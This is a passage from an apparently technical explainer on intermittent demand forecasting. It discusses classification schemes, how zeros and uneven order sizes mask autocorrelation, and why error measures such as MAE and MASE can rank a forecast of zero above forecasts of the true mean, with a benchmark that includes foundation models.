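If SBA had never been proposed, the cut-offs in the last row might have become the standard. Series B, with a CV² of 1.0, would then be classed as intermittent instead of lumpy, even though its demand would be the same. SBA displaced the exact correction because it was more accurate whenever the ADI was above 1.25, where its lower variance more than made up for its remaining bias.

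An older scheme came closer to measuring difficulty. In 1984 Williams split the variability of demand over a lead time into its causes. In the form that Babiloni and colleagues give, with a fixed lead time of L periods and an average of n orders per period, the squared CV of lead-time demand is

CV² of the number of orders / L + CV² of sizes / (n × L)

If the lead time varies, there is a third term. For Series A over seven months, the first term is 0.33 and the second 0.08. The square root of their sum is 0.64, which equals the error floor of 6.72 units divided by the mean of 10.5. For Series B the terms are 0.33 and 0.48, and the square root of their sum is 0.90. Williams's first two terms measure how much the timing and the size of orders each add to the floor over the period the planner needs to forecast.

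Williams had no general reason for the borders between his classes, and Syntetos criticised them as arbitrary and suitable only for the company whose stock Williams was analysing. Eaves and Kingsman later extended the scheme for the Royal Air Force and, according to Babiloni and colleagues, assigned each class a percentage of the items instead of setting fixed borders. Syntetos avoided arbitrary cut-offs by answering a narrower question.

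Selection schemes have brought little improvement even as a way of choosing methods. Kourentzes tested picking the method with the lowest past error for each series. This performed about as well as the theoretical schemes, and it was not substantially better than using one method for every series, in either forecast accuracy or simulated stock control.

### Do the classes help to train other models?

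The class of a series might still be useful as a description of its shape. A neural network that learns from many series at once could benefit if they all behave alike. Grimm, Straub and colleagues tested this on the daily Walmart sales from the M5 competition in *On the Relevance of Demand Pattern Categorization* (2025).

They began by sorting 30,490 series with the original cut-offs. This gave 22,168 intermittent, 5,528 lumpy, 1,914 smooth and 880 erratic series. They then forecast the next 28 days with Croston's method and SBA. SBA had the lower mean squared error in every class, including the smooth one, where the scheme recommends Croston's method:

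| Class | SBA | Croston | SBA lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 21.72 | 33.70 | 36% |
| Erratic | 31.57 | 41.65 | 24% |
| Lumpy | 10.64 | 11.87 | 10% |
| Intermittent | 2.04 | 2.25 | 9% |

Grimm and colleagues suggest that the data explain the disagreement with the 2005 test, since the Walmart series are over 1,900 days long and the car-part series had 24 periods. But the 36% gap in the smooth class is far too large to come from the properties that the 2005 comparison analysed. SBA only reduces Croston's forecast by a fixed percentage, so for a gap that large, either Croston's forecasts were well above actual sales or the two methods ran with different settings. The ranking was also unstable. In a random sample of 150 series from each class, Croston's method had the lower error for the intermittent series, 2.47 against 2.88, and still lost in the smooth class, the reverse of the scheme's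 advice in both cases.

The training experiment used this sample of 600 series and two kinds of neural network: a multi-layer perceptron, which is a simple network of connected layers, and an LSTM, which processes a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier values. Grimm and colleagues trained each network in three ways. They trained it on each series alone, on all the series of one class before fine-tuning it to the individual series, and on all 600 series before the same fine-tuning. The mean squared errors were:

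| Training | Multi-layer perceptron | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Each series alone | 20.97 | 20.83 |
| By class | 19.03 | 19.19 |
| All series together | 19.17 | 21.25 |

SBA, which needs no training, scored 19.17. Training the perceptron on each class separately reduced its error by less than 1% compared with training it on all the series together. The LSTM's error fell by about 10%, but that network had done worse when trained on all the series than on single series, so part of the improvement may come from a problem with the network and not from the classes. The experiment also had no groups of 150 randomly chosen series, so we can't tell whether a network gained from training on similar series or only from training on a different number of them.

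When trained separately on each class, the perceptron had lower errors than SBA for intermittent series (1.68 against 2.88) and lumpy ones (8.29 against 9.92), but higher errors for erratic and smooth series. Sales are much higher in the erratic and smooth classes, so their errors dominate the overall mean. A retailer could reasonably use the perceptron for products with many zeros and SBA for the rest, as Grimm and colleagues suggest. Their SBA forecasts took less than a minute and a half to compute.

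## What does low autocorrelation say about predictability?

The error floors of 2.54 units for Series A and 3.57 for Series B rest on the assumption that one month's demand carries no information about the next. Forecasters often check this assumption by computing the autocorrelation. A value near zero limits what a simple forecast from past demand can achieve, but it does not prove that demand is random. Zeros and uneven order sizes push the autocorrelation towards zero even when demand has a strong pattern, and in a short record a small value is hard to distinguish from zero.

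### What a given autocorrelation is worth

Suppose the lag-1 autocorrelation is r, and a forecaster adds some multiple b of the latest deviation from the mean:

forecast = mean + b × (latest demand − mean)

The mean squared error of this forecast is the variance of demand times (1 − 2br + b²). When b equals r, the error is smallest, at 1 − r² times the variance. The latest observation therefore explains a share r² of the variance, and the typical error (RMSE) falls to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of demand.

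| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance explained | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 40% |

If Series A had an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1, the forecast would be 1.2 units after an empty month and 2.2 after an order for 5, and the RMSE would fall from 2.54 to 2.49. The benefit also fades quickly for months further ahead. If the autocorrelation is 0.2 at lag 1, 0.04 at lag 2 and so on, the forecasts for the three months after that order are 2.2, 1.64 and 1.53, and later forecasts approach the mean of 1.5.

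If demand has no autocorrelation at any lag, the best value of b is zero. The long-run mean is then the best linear forecast, meaning the best that a weighted sum of past demands can give. This forecast is a flat line, which is the correct mean forecast for Series A and B, though planners sometimes mistake it for a software fault.

The r² rule applies only to forecasts from a single past observation. If the mean of a series drifts slowly and this drift accounts for 20% of the variance, the autocorrelation is about 0.2 at many lags. A single past month then explains only about 4% of the variance, but averaging many past months to track the drift can explain up to 20%.

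### How zeros dilute the autocorrelation

Demand in two neighbouring months contributes to a positive autocorrelation mainly when both months have orders, which is rare in a sparse series. The effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose first that orders arrive independently, but each order's size has a correlation of ρ with the size of the order before. Two neighbouring months both have orders with probability p², and the average product of their sizes is then μ² + ρσ². Subtracting the squared mean demand, p²μ², leaves a covariance of p²ρσ². The variance of demand can be written as pμ²(CV² + 1 − p), where CV² is that of the sizes, so

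autocorrelation = p × CV² × ρ / (CV² + 1 − p)

Now suppose that the sizes are independent, but occurrence (whether a month has an order) has a correlation of ρ from one month to the next. The covariance of occurrence is ρp(1 − p), and multiplying it by μ² gives the covariance of demand. Dividing by the same variance gives

autocorrelation = (1 − p) × ρ / (CV² + 1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to the two running examples and to the typical Royal Air Force and industrial spare parts from the first section.

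| | Correlation of 0.8 between sizes | Correlation of 0.5 in occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Series B | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Royal Air Force parts | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Industrial spare parts | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Autocorrelation can be low even when demand has a pattern, because frequent zeros hide patterns in the sizes and uneven sizes hide patterns in the timing. Correlation between sizes, however strong, can't by itself raise the autocorrelation above p, the probability that a period has demand.

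The loss matters because a forecaster who looks at the order sizes directly can use the pattern. If successive order sizes in Series B had a correlation of 0.8, the order after one for 15 units would average 13, so the monthly forecast would be 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 units instead of 1.5. Forecasting from the last order's size, however long ago it came, would explain 11% of the variance, compared with the 2% suggested by the autocorrelation of 0.14.

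### How much of it is noise?

When demand is independent, the autocorrelation estimated from n periods lies within about ±1.96/√n of zero 95% of the time. This band is ±0.40 for 24 months and ±0.21 for 84. Both diluted values for Series B, 0.14 and 0.21, fall inside even the 84-month band. The band would shrink to ±0.14 after 16 years of data, but about half of all records from a series with a true autocorrelation of 0.14 would still give an estimate inside it.

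Testing sizes and occurrence separately removes the dilution. Over 84 months, a correlation of 0.5 in occurrence is well outside the ±0.21 band. Series B would have about 25 orders in that time, giving a band of ±0.39 for sizes, so a correlation of 0.8 between sizes is also well outside its band. Separate tests don't help much with the sparsest products. A Royal Air Force part with eight orders in 84 months has a band of about ±0.7 for its sizes, and if the orders fell at random, there would be a 48% chance that no two were in neighbouring months.

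Checking many lags separately makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve lags and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, a random series has a 46% chance of at least one apparently significant autocorrelation. The Ljung–Box test avoids this by adding up the squared autocorrelations at several lags and comparing the total with what independent data would produce.

Sandmann and Bober (2010), in *Stochastic Models for Intermittent Demands Forecasting and Stock Control*, applied this test to 54 slow-moving items from Siemens's medical equipment business, with records from September 1994 to May 2008. They tested the intervals between orders and the order sizes separately, and rejected independence for only two items, about as many as a test at the 5% level would reject among 54 random series. The dependence in those two was very weak.

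Other researchers have found more dependence. *Forecasting intermittent demand in manufacturing* (1994), by Willemain and colleagues, compared Croston's method with exponential smoothing on industrial data and on artificial data made to violate Croston's assumptions, and found Croston's method better overall. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020), by Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues, reports that the 1994 analysis also showed that the intervals between orders are autocorrelated.

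Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of the Correlation of Electric Materials on Forecasting*, cite earlier work that found negative autocorrelation in one set of spare parts and marked correlation in Royal Air Force data. In their own data, 36 months of demand for 1,040 electricity supplies, the autocorrelation of sizes and intervals was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. These figures are hard to trust because they also report a correlation between size and interval of within ±0.1 for 1,001 of the 1,040 items. A 36-month record has at most 35 intervals, and with so few, chance alone would put more than half of the items outside that range. Their calculation must therefore differ from the usual one.

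### Runs of orders and regular gaps

The Ljung–Box test on intervals checks whether long intervals tend to follow long ones, not whether the intervals are regular. A part that wears out every ten months, give or take a month, can have independent intervals and so show no autocorrelation in the test, even though its demand is easy to predict.

The hazard rate captures this kind of pattern. It is the chance of an order this month, given the number of months since the last one. For Series A and B the rate is always 30%. If it instead falls as the wait grows, orders come in runs, and if it rises, they come at regular gaps.

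The simplest model of runs is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of an order depends only on whether the previous month had one. With p at 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between occurrences in successive months, the chance is 65% after a month with an order and 15% after a month without. The forecast for Series B is then 3.25 units after an order and 0.75 after an empty month, which explains 10% of the variance and lowers the RMSE from 3.57 to 3.38. Squaring the autocorrelation of the whole series, 0.21, gives only 4%, because variation in order size adds noise to the signal from whether an order occurred. For Series A, which has more even order sizes, the chain explains 20% of the variance and lowers the RMSE from 2.54 to 2.27.

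Willemain, Smart and Schwarz built a Markov chain of this kind into a patented forecasting method that simulates many possible futures. The chain determines which months have orders. The method draws order sizes from past orders and varies them slightly so that sizes outside the record can occur. In *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories* (2004), they report that it forecast lead-time demand better than exponential smoothing or Croston's method on nine industrial datasets. A published reply, *Comments on a patented bootstrapping method for forecasting intermittent demand*, points out that the 2004 paper used the wrong lead-time distribution for both rival methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the chain contributes.

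Regular gaps between orders arise when parts wear out, or when a few large customers order in bulk and return only when they run low. Syntetos, Babai and Luo (2015), in *Forecasting of Compound Erlang Demand*, model these gaps with the Erlang distribution, which describes the wait for every r-th event in a random stream (r is not an autocorrelation here). For example, a shop that sells single units at random and reorders after every tenth sale sends its supplier orders at Erlang intervals with r = 10. The standard deviation of the intervals is 1/√r of their mean, or 32%, against 84% for Series A. Syntetos, Babai and Luo found that SBA's advantage over exponential smoothing grows with r, because regular intervals make the estimated mean more stable. SBA's forecast is still a flat line, though, so it doesn't reflect when the next order is due.

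*Dancing to the Rhythm of Demand* (Van der Auweraer, Van Pelt and Arts, 2026) describes a product from a specialty chemicals maker that had seven orders in 53 periods. They came in periods 1, 7, 13, 21, 31, 40 and 51, each for 3 to 6 units. Anyone looking at these dates would expect the next order around period 60. Yet the lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.14, and no lag exceeds 0.20 in absolute value, so all are within the ±0.27 band for 53 periods. The gaps of 6 to 11 periods are regular enough to help with forecasting but too uneven to produce a strong autocorrelation at any single lag.

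Van der Auweraer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the intervals between orders. By their estimates, the chance of an order is almost zero just after the last one, about 18% in the seventh period and 57% in the tenth. If new stock arrives at once and the planner wants to meet demand in 90% of periods, the best policy is to hold no stock for the first six periods and then build it up. A policy that doesn't take into account the time since the last order holds four units all the time.

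Such products are fairly common in that company. Of its 865 items, 505 had an estimated hazard rate that rises with the wait, and the rise was significant at the 10% level for 287. If none of the items had a rhythm, about 87 would show a significant rise by chance. A rhythm is more valuable when it is more regular. In simulations by Van der Auweraer and colleagues, a constant stock level cost 18% more than the best policy when the standard deviation of the intervals was 20% of their mean, 2.3% more at 60%, and only 0.4% more at 80%, which is close to the irregularity of Series A.

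Türkmen and colleagues tested an extreme case with artificial hourly data, in which orders arrived exactly every 20 hours and varied in size around 5 units. Such a series has an autocorrelation of only −0.04 at lag 1 but 0.83 at lag 20, so a forecaster who checks enough lags will find the pattern. Croston's method, SBA and TSB all produced nearly flat forecasts. The RMSE was 1.22 for Croston's method and 1.18 for a model with a more flexible distribution of intervals, while someone who knew the schedule could achieve an RMSE of about 0.5. The flexible model could not represent an exact schedule because its intervals follow a negative binomial distribution, which at this mean has a standard deviation of at least 4.4 hours.

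### When order size depends on the gap

Suppose a customer uses 1.5 units of a product every month, has a 30% chance of ordering in any month, and orders enough to replace everything used since the last order. The mean order is 5 units, as in Series A and B, but here a longer gap leads to a larger order. If p is the chance of an order, the lag-1 autocorrelation is −p/2, or −0.15. Its square suggests that past demand explains 2% of the variance. A forecast that multiplies the 30% chance by the amount used since the last order explains 15%.

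There is little evidence of this pattern in real data. Van der Auweraer and colleagues found a significant correlation between size and interval in 50 of their 865 items (5.8%), but a test at the 5% level would flag nearly as many by chance. Türkmen and colleagues consider a link in the other direction plausible, with a large order leading to a long gap because the customer has stocked up.

Altay, Litteral and Rudisill (2012), in *Effects of correlation on intermittent demand forecasting and stock control*, simulated demand with correlation between successive sizes, between successive intervals, or between size and interval. Negative autocorrelation led to higher service levels (customers found the product in stock more often) than positive autocorrelation, while costs hardly changed. The differences were larger for more intermittent demand. When size and interval were correlated, positive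 correlation raised service levels and negative correlation lowered them.

These signs make sense because a planner has to cover a whole lead time. Positive and negative autocorrelation of the same strength make next month's demand equally predictable, but they affect the lead-time total differently. The total varies more when high months follow high months, as they do with positive autocorrelation, and less when negative autocorrelation makes high and low months partly cancel. For Series A over seven months, the standard deviation of total demand is 6.7 units if months are independent, 8.0 if the autocorrelation is 0.2 at lag 1 and fades geometrically, and 5.6 if it starts at −0.2. Under the same bell-curve approximation as before, a planner who assumes independence and stocks 19 units for a 90% target would reach about 86% in the positive case and 94% in the negative one.

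The same reasoning explains the link between order size and interval. A customer who buys whatever was used since the last order can't buy much more or less than 10.5 units in seven months, because larger orders follow longer gaps. The standard deviation of the seven-month total is 5.7 units, compared with 8.6 if the months were independent.

### Seasons, promotions and known dates

Seasonal demand produces only a weak autocorrelation at a lag of one year. In the earlier example, Series A has a 50% chance of demand in each month of one half of the year and a 10% chance in each month of the other. Its autocorrelation is 0.10 at lag 1 and 0.16 at lag 12. The record would need to cover more than 13 years for the band to shrink to 0.16. A forecaster who knows the seasonal pattern can still explain 16% of the variance. Demand twelve months ago explains only 2% on its own, because a single past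 month is a poor guide to the chance of an order.

Promotions can affect demand without creating any autocorrelation. Suppose a shop promotes a product in one month out of five, chosen at random, and the chance of demand is 70% in those months and 20% in the others. The overall chance is still 30%, and the autocorrelation is exactly zero at every lag, but knowing the promotion calendar explains 16% of the variance, as much as the seasonal pattern does. Türkmen and colleagues list discounts and holidays as information that a forecasting model could use. For spare parts, Van der Auweraer and colleagues point to research on maintenance plans and service contracts. If every order came from an overhaul with a known date, only the order sizes would remain uncertain, even if the dates looked random in the sales record.

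### Spectral entropy: all the lags in one number

Analysts who don't want to inspect each lag can use spectral entropy, which summarises all of them. Any series can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, from slow swings to month-by-month alternation. The spectrum f gives the share of the variance at each frequency, and it contains the same information as the full set of autocorrelations. If all the autocorrelations are zero, the spectrum is flat. A seasonal series has a peak at the yearly frequency instead. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread:

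H = −∫ f(ω) log f(ω) dω

where the frequency ω runs from −π to π. Its highest possible value is log 2π, for a flat spectrum. Wang, Klee and Roos (2025), in *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, turn it into a score called spectral predictability:

spectral predictability = 1 − H / log 2π

The score is 0 for a flat spectrum and rises as the variance concentrates at a few frequencies. If the autocorrelation is r at lag 1 and decays geometrically, the score is −log(1 − r²) / log 2π, which is 0.02 for r = 0.2, 0.16 for r = 0.5 and 0.56 for r = 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest treating scores below 0.2 as a sign of low forecastability, which here means r below about 0.55.

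The score depends only on the autocorrelations, so zeros and uneven sizes lower its true value in the same way. For Series B with runs of orders, where the chance of demand swings between 15% and 65%, the true score is 0.03, and for the random promotions it is exactly 0. Estimates from real records are too high when demand is random, because the spectrum of a short random series is never perfectly flat. Wang and colleagues found that adding zeros to unpredictable series raises the score slightly further. They recommend comparing a product's score with that of random series of the same length and share of zeros, and advise caution with monthly retail data.

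## Why can a forecast of zero score best?

For Series A and Series B, the best mean forecast is a flat line at 1.5 units a month. In comparisons of forecasting methods, it often ranks below a forecast of zero for every month, which would leave the planner with no stock. This happens because different forecasts score best on different error measures, and when more than half of all periods have no demand, zero scores best on several popular ones.

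### Squared error and absolute error

Mean squared error is lowest when the forecast equals mean demand, as the derivation of the error floor showed. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss regardless of direction, is lowest when the forecast equals the median. Suppose the forecast for Series A rises from 0 to 0.1. The miss grows by 0.1 in the 70% of months without demand and shrinks by 0.1 in the other 30%, so the MAE rises by 0.04. Raising a forecast lowers the MAE only while demand exceeds the forecast more than half the time.

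Exact figures depend on the full distribution of order sizes. In Series A, let each order be one unit plus a Poisson count with a mean of 4, which gives the mean of 5 and the variance of 4 used so far.

| Forecast for every month | MAE | RMSE | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.95 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 (mean demand) | 2.11 | 2.54 | 0 |
| 5 (a typical order) | 3.97 | 4.32 | +3.5 |

Compared with forecasting the true mean, forecasting zero lowers the MAE by 29% but raises the RMSE by 16%. The forecaster Steve Morlidge, quoted in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, points out that forecasting zero gives the lowest MAE whenever at least half the periods are zero, however large the orders are. In Series B, forecasting zero again gives an MAE of 1.5, while forecasting the true mean gives at least 2.1.

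Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, calls MAE and its scaled versions "inherently unsuitable for count data". His talk on the same work, *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (2016), used three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. Forecasting zero gives the lowest expected MAE for all three, although the third product sells twelve times as much as the first. For forecasting in general, Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that comparisons of point forecasts can be badly misleading unless the error measure matches what the forecasters were asked to predict.

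Another drawback of medians for planners is that they don't add up across months. In the earlier stock example, Series A has a median of zero in each of the seven months, but the median of the seven-month total is 10 units. The monthly means of 1.5 do add up to the mean of the total, 10.5.

Squared error ranks the forecasts correctly, but only by a small margin when demand is sparse or lumpy. The RMSE of a zero forecast is √(1 + 1/CV²) times the error floor, where CV is the whole-series CV. This is 16% above the floor for Series A, 8% for Series B and less than 4% for the typical Royal Air Force part.

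### Scaled, percentage and quantile measures

Forecasters who compare many products usually need a measure that doesn't depend on sales volume. The table gives the best constant forecast for Series A under the common measures of this kind.

| Measure | Ideal forecast for Series A |
|---|---|
| RMSE, RMSSE | 1.5 |
| MAE, MASE, wMAPE | 0 |
| MAPE | undefined, or 4 if empty months are left out |
| sMAPE | 0 |
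| Mean error, periods in stock | 1.5 |
| Pinball loss at the 50% level | 0 |
| Pinball loss at the 90% level | 6 |

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's MAE by the MAE on past data of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous period's demand. For Series A the naive forecast has an MAE of 2.30, so the MASE is 0.65 for zero and 0.92 for the true mean. If all orders were the same size, the true mean would have a MASE of exactly 1 at any share of zeros, so it would look no better than the naive forecast. A zero forecast would score 0.71 with 70% zeros and 0.56 with 90%. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squared errors instead and takes the square root of the ratio. For any independent series the true mean has an RMSSE of 0.71, because the naive forecast's RMSE is √2 times the true mean's. RMSSE can therefore rank methods, but a low value doesn't mean that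 a product is easy to forecast.

**Percentage errors.** The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by that period's demand, which is impossible when demand is zero, so some software leaves those periods out. Kolassa (2023) reports in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* that the treatment of zeros strongly affects both the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it. In Series A, when the empty months are left out, a forecast of 4 units has the lowest MAPE, at 37%, compared with 65% for the true mean. A planner who ordered to that forecast would order almost three times as much as customers buy.

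The weighted version, wMAPE, divides the total absolute error by total demand. This avoids division by zero, but a forecast of zero always scores 100%, while a forecast of Series A's true mean scores 140%.

The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides each absolute error by the average of forecast and demand. In a month with no demand, this gives 200% for any positive forecast (Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, 2023, textbook chapter *Error measures*), but programs usually count a forecast of exactly zero as no error. For Series A, forecasting 0 every month therefore scores 60%, while forecasting 0.01 scores almost 200%. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) conclude in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that a method needs to predict exact zeros to do well on sMAPE.

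**Bias and periods in stock.** The mean error, often called bias, is the average of forecast minus demand. The scaled mean error divides it by the same naive error as MASE. Periods in stock measures how long a bias would affect a warehouse. Suppose the warehouse receives the forecast quantity every month and ships whatever customers order. If the forecast is zero, its average shortage for Series A is 1.5 units after one month, 3 after two and 18 after twelve. These twelve shortages add up to 117 units, or 78 times mean demand, which is recorded as −78.

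Neither measure is enough on its own. Errors in opposite directions cancel when bias is calculated, so repeating last month's demand has no bias in Series A, but its RMSE is 3.59 instead of 2.54.

**Pinball loss.** This measure is for quantile forecasts. At the 90% level, each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1, so the average loss is lowest at the 90% quantile. For Series A that quantile is 6 units, with an average loss of 0.57, against 1.35 for a forecast of zero. The 80% quantile is 4 units, but every quantile up to the 70% level is zero. A forecast of zero therefore scores worse than the best forecast only at levels above the share of zeros.

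### A test on Series A

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested whether TimesFM-3, a model that Google released in August 2026, forecasts better than classical methods. It is a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series and then applied to new series without further training. Public benchmarks are a poor test of such models because the training data may include the benchmark series, so Ebrahim and colleagues simulated new series from nine known processes, one of which is exactly Series A.

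They fixed the methods, the error measures and five hypotheses in writing before producing any forecasts. For each process they simulated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 periods) and forecast the next 12 periods. They expected TimesFM-3 to do better than the classical methods on intermittent demand.

TimesFM-3 had a MASE 22% to 27% lower than the best general-purpose classical method, depending on the length of the series, but its RMSSE was higher at every length. The model produces nine deciles (the 10% to 90% quantiles) and uses the median as its point forecast, and the median of Series A is zero.

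Ebrahim and colleagues then added some simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero. Another uses only the past record, taking its mean as the point forecast and its deciles as the predictive distribution. They also scored TimesFM-3 a second time, using the average of its nine deciles as the point forecast. The table gives the range of results over the four lengths. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2 and TiRex are other foundation models, and AutoARIMA is a classical method that forecasts from weighted past values and errors.

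| Forecast | MASE | Scaled mean error | RMSSE | Scaled pinball loss | Periods in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every period | 0.668–0.718 | −0.72 to −0.67 | 0.785–0.825 | – | −91 to −81 |
| Past record | 0.924–0.975 | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 | −13 to −3 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | −0.67 to −0.57 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 | −81 to −74 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of deciles | 0.915–1.002 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 | −10 to −4 |
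| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.678–0.770 | −0.67 to −0.59 | 0.777–0.806 | 0.289–0.324 | −81 to −74 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.708–0.786 | −0.59 to −0.54 | 0.758–0.789 | 0.294–0.328 | −72 to −65 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.681–0.750 | −0.66 to −0.63 | 0.776–0.808 | 0.290–0.323 | −81 to −76 |
| TiRex | 0.683–0.776 | −0.67 to −0.58 | 0.771–0.800 | 0.289–0.324 | −81 to −73 |
| SBA | 0.921–1.025 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.694–0.763 | – | −7 to 2 |
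| TSB | 0.916–0.971 | −0.10 to 0.00 | 0.716–0.764 | – | −17 to −1 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 | −12 to −3 |

The zero forecast had the lowest MASE at every length. The results are close to the values calculated above (0.65 for zero and 0.92 for the true mean) but mostly a little higher, partly because a short record gives an unreliable scale. All five foundation models had nearly the same bias as the zero forecast, so a planner who stocked only the amounts in their point forecasts would run out repeatedly.

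With the mean of its deciles as the point forecast, TimesFM-3 had almost no bias, and its RMSSE matched that of the past record. Its MASE rose by about a third, although the model and its predictive distribution had not changed. Someone looking only at MASE would conclude that the forecast had become much worse.

TimesFM-3's pinball loss was about 15% below that of the classical methods, but this isn't evidence of skill either. The classical methods took their quantiles from bell curves, which give some probability to negative demand. The deciles of the past record had a slightly lower loss than TimesFM-3 at every length. The table doesn't list the zero forecast's pinball loss, but averaged over the nine deciles it is exactly half the MASE, or 0.334 to 0.359. That range is lower than AutoARIMA's, which is 0.341 to 0.380, so even a measure designed for distributions can give a forecast of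 zero a better score than a serious method.

Ebrahim and colleagues also varied the demand probability between 0.1 and 0.6. Raising the probability by 0.14 increased TimesFM-3's MASE relative to AutoARIMA's by about 42%. We would expect this if TimesFM-3's advantage came from forecasting close to zero, because the median is no longer zero once more than half the periods have demand. Croston-type methods had the lower RMSSE throughout.

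The values in Series A are independent over time, which is the most favourable case for forecasting from the past record. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a foundation model would find a real pattern in other demand data.

### The same problem in real data

In *When Does Pooling Pay?* (Bai and Chu, 2025), a forecast of zero had the lowest MAE in three of five public collections, which together hold more than 19,000 series. For the Royal Air Force parts it also had the lowest scaled pinball loss averaged over five levels from 10% to 90%, at 0.267 against 0.268 for the best other method. A typical part has zero demand in 90% of periods, so zero is the correct quantile at all five levels. The zero forecast scored worse only at levels of 95% and above. For the car parts with fewer zeros, its loss was 0.561 against 0.294 for the best method.

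Some published rankings may have favoured forecasts biased towards zero because they relied on MAE or MASE. *Why do zeroes happen?* (Svetunkov and Sroginis, 2025) cites two such studies of machine-learning methods for intermittent demand. In the first, published in 2021, a support vector machine did well against several other methods. In the second, published in 2022, two tree-based models outperformed simple conventional ones.

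Large errors can also make measures rank methods differently. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) tested seven single methods on the Royal Air Force parts. Over a 12-month test, CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had the lowest MAE, 1.93 against 2.28 for the runner-up. Its RMSSE was the second worst, 0.704 against 0.601 for the best method. Over three months the RMSSE gap was 56%. Forecasting near zero raises RMSE by less than 4% for a typical part of this kind, so it can't explain a gap that large. Kislinskii and Hameed attribute the gap to occasional large errors, which seems right. They report neither bias nor the score of a zero forecast, so we don't know how much of CatBoost's low MAE came from forecasting close to zero.

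Their results also suggest that RMSSE can favour a forecast of zero if the test period is short. Researchers commonly calculate an RMSSE for each series and then average these values. If a part has a 10% chance of demand each month and orders are always for one unit, 73% of three-month tests contain no demand, and a forecast of zero has no error in them. Across all three-month tests, the average RMSE is 0.163 for the zero forecast and 0.222 for the true mean of 0.1. Over twelve months the zero forecast still scores better, with 0.260 against 0.272. The true mean ranks first if the forecaster averages the squared scaled errors over all series before taking the square root.

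Kislinskii and Hameed scored every method twice, first with the original forecasts and then with the forecasts rounded to whole units, which turns anything below half a unit into zero. Rounding lowered SBA's RMSSE by 15% over three months and by 5% over twelve. This fits the calculation, but forecasts for these parts tend to be too high in the final year of the data, so lowering them in any way might have helped.

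### Which measures to report together

For point forecasts, RMSSE and scaled mean error work well together. Both favour the true mean, and the mean error shows the bias of a zero forecast that RMSSE barely penalises. A zero forecast of a Royal Air Force part may have an RMSE within 4% of the floor, but its bias is always −100% of mean demand. The bias needs to be averaged over many products because, as Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen warn, a long run of zeros can make a good forecast look biased. Over a 12-month test of Series A, average demand has a standard error of 49% of the mean.

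Kolassa advises anyone who has to report MAE, MASE or wMAPE to report bias as well. Bias shows whether a low score comes from forecasting too little. On real spare parts data, for example, Chin and colleagues found that the forecast with the better MASE was biased low and gave worse stock service. Reporting wMAPE alongside MASE adds nothing, since both have the same ideal forecast. Using MASE and RMSSE together is fair only if the forecaster submits a median for MASE and a mean for RMSSE.

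In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich and colleagues (2013) propose comparing forecasts with the mean of the demand process instead of each period's demand. In their simulations, MAE, the median absolute error and a modified MAPE ranked exponential smoothing, Croston's method and a forecast of zero incorrectly for some kinds of intermittent demand, while the mean-based measures ranked them correctly. With real data the mean has to be estimated, and the estimate is poor for products with sparse demand.

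RMSSE and bias don't measure the risk of unusually large demand. Kolassa compares a Poisson distribution with a more spread-out one, both with a mean of 0.4 and a median of zero. Every point forecast measure has the same ideal forecast for both, but demand above three units is 34 times as likely under the second. A planner who sets safety stock therefore also needs the pinball loss at high quantiles. Damato and colleagues pair RMSSE with quantile scores at five levels from 50% to 99.5%. For a part with 90% zeros, only the two highest levels, 97.5% and 99.5%, can distinguish a useful forecast from a forecast of zero.

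The choice of measure matters less for many other kinds of series. *On the Selection of Forecasting Accuracy Measures* found only small discrepancies between measures in a large empirical study. Kolassa's *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* explains that absolute and squared error agree on the ideal forecast when the predictive distribution is symmetric, but a distribution with 70% of its probability at zero is far from symmetric.

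A simple check is to include a forecast of zero in every comparison. If it ranks near the top, the ranking mostly reflects how close each method's forecasts are to zero, and a method that beats SBA or the historical mean on the same error measure may not predict demand any better.

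## Do the three signals predict the errors that forecasters get?

The formulas so far give the smallest error that any forecaster could reach. Experiments test whether the errors of actual methods follow the same signals. In one simulation the error depends mostly on how uneven the order sizes are, and in another it depends mostly on the gaps between orders. The results differ because only the second simulation divides the error by mean demand.

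### Eighty scenarios with errors in units

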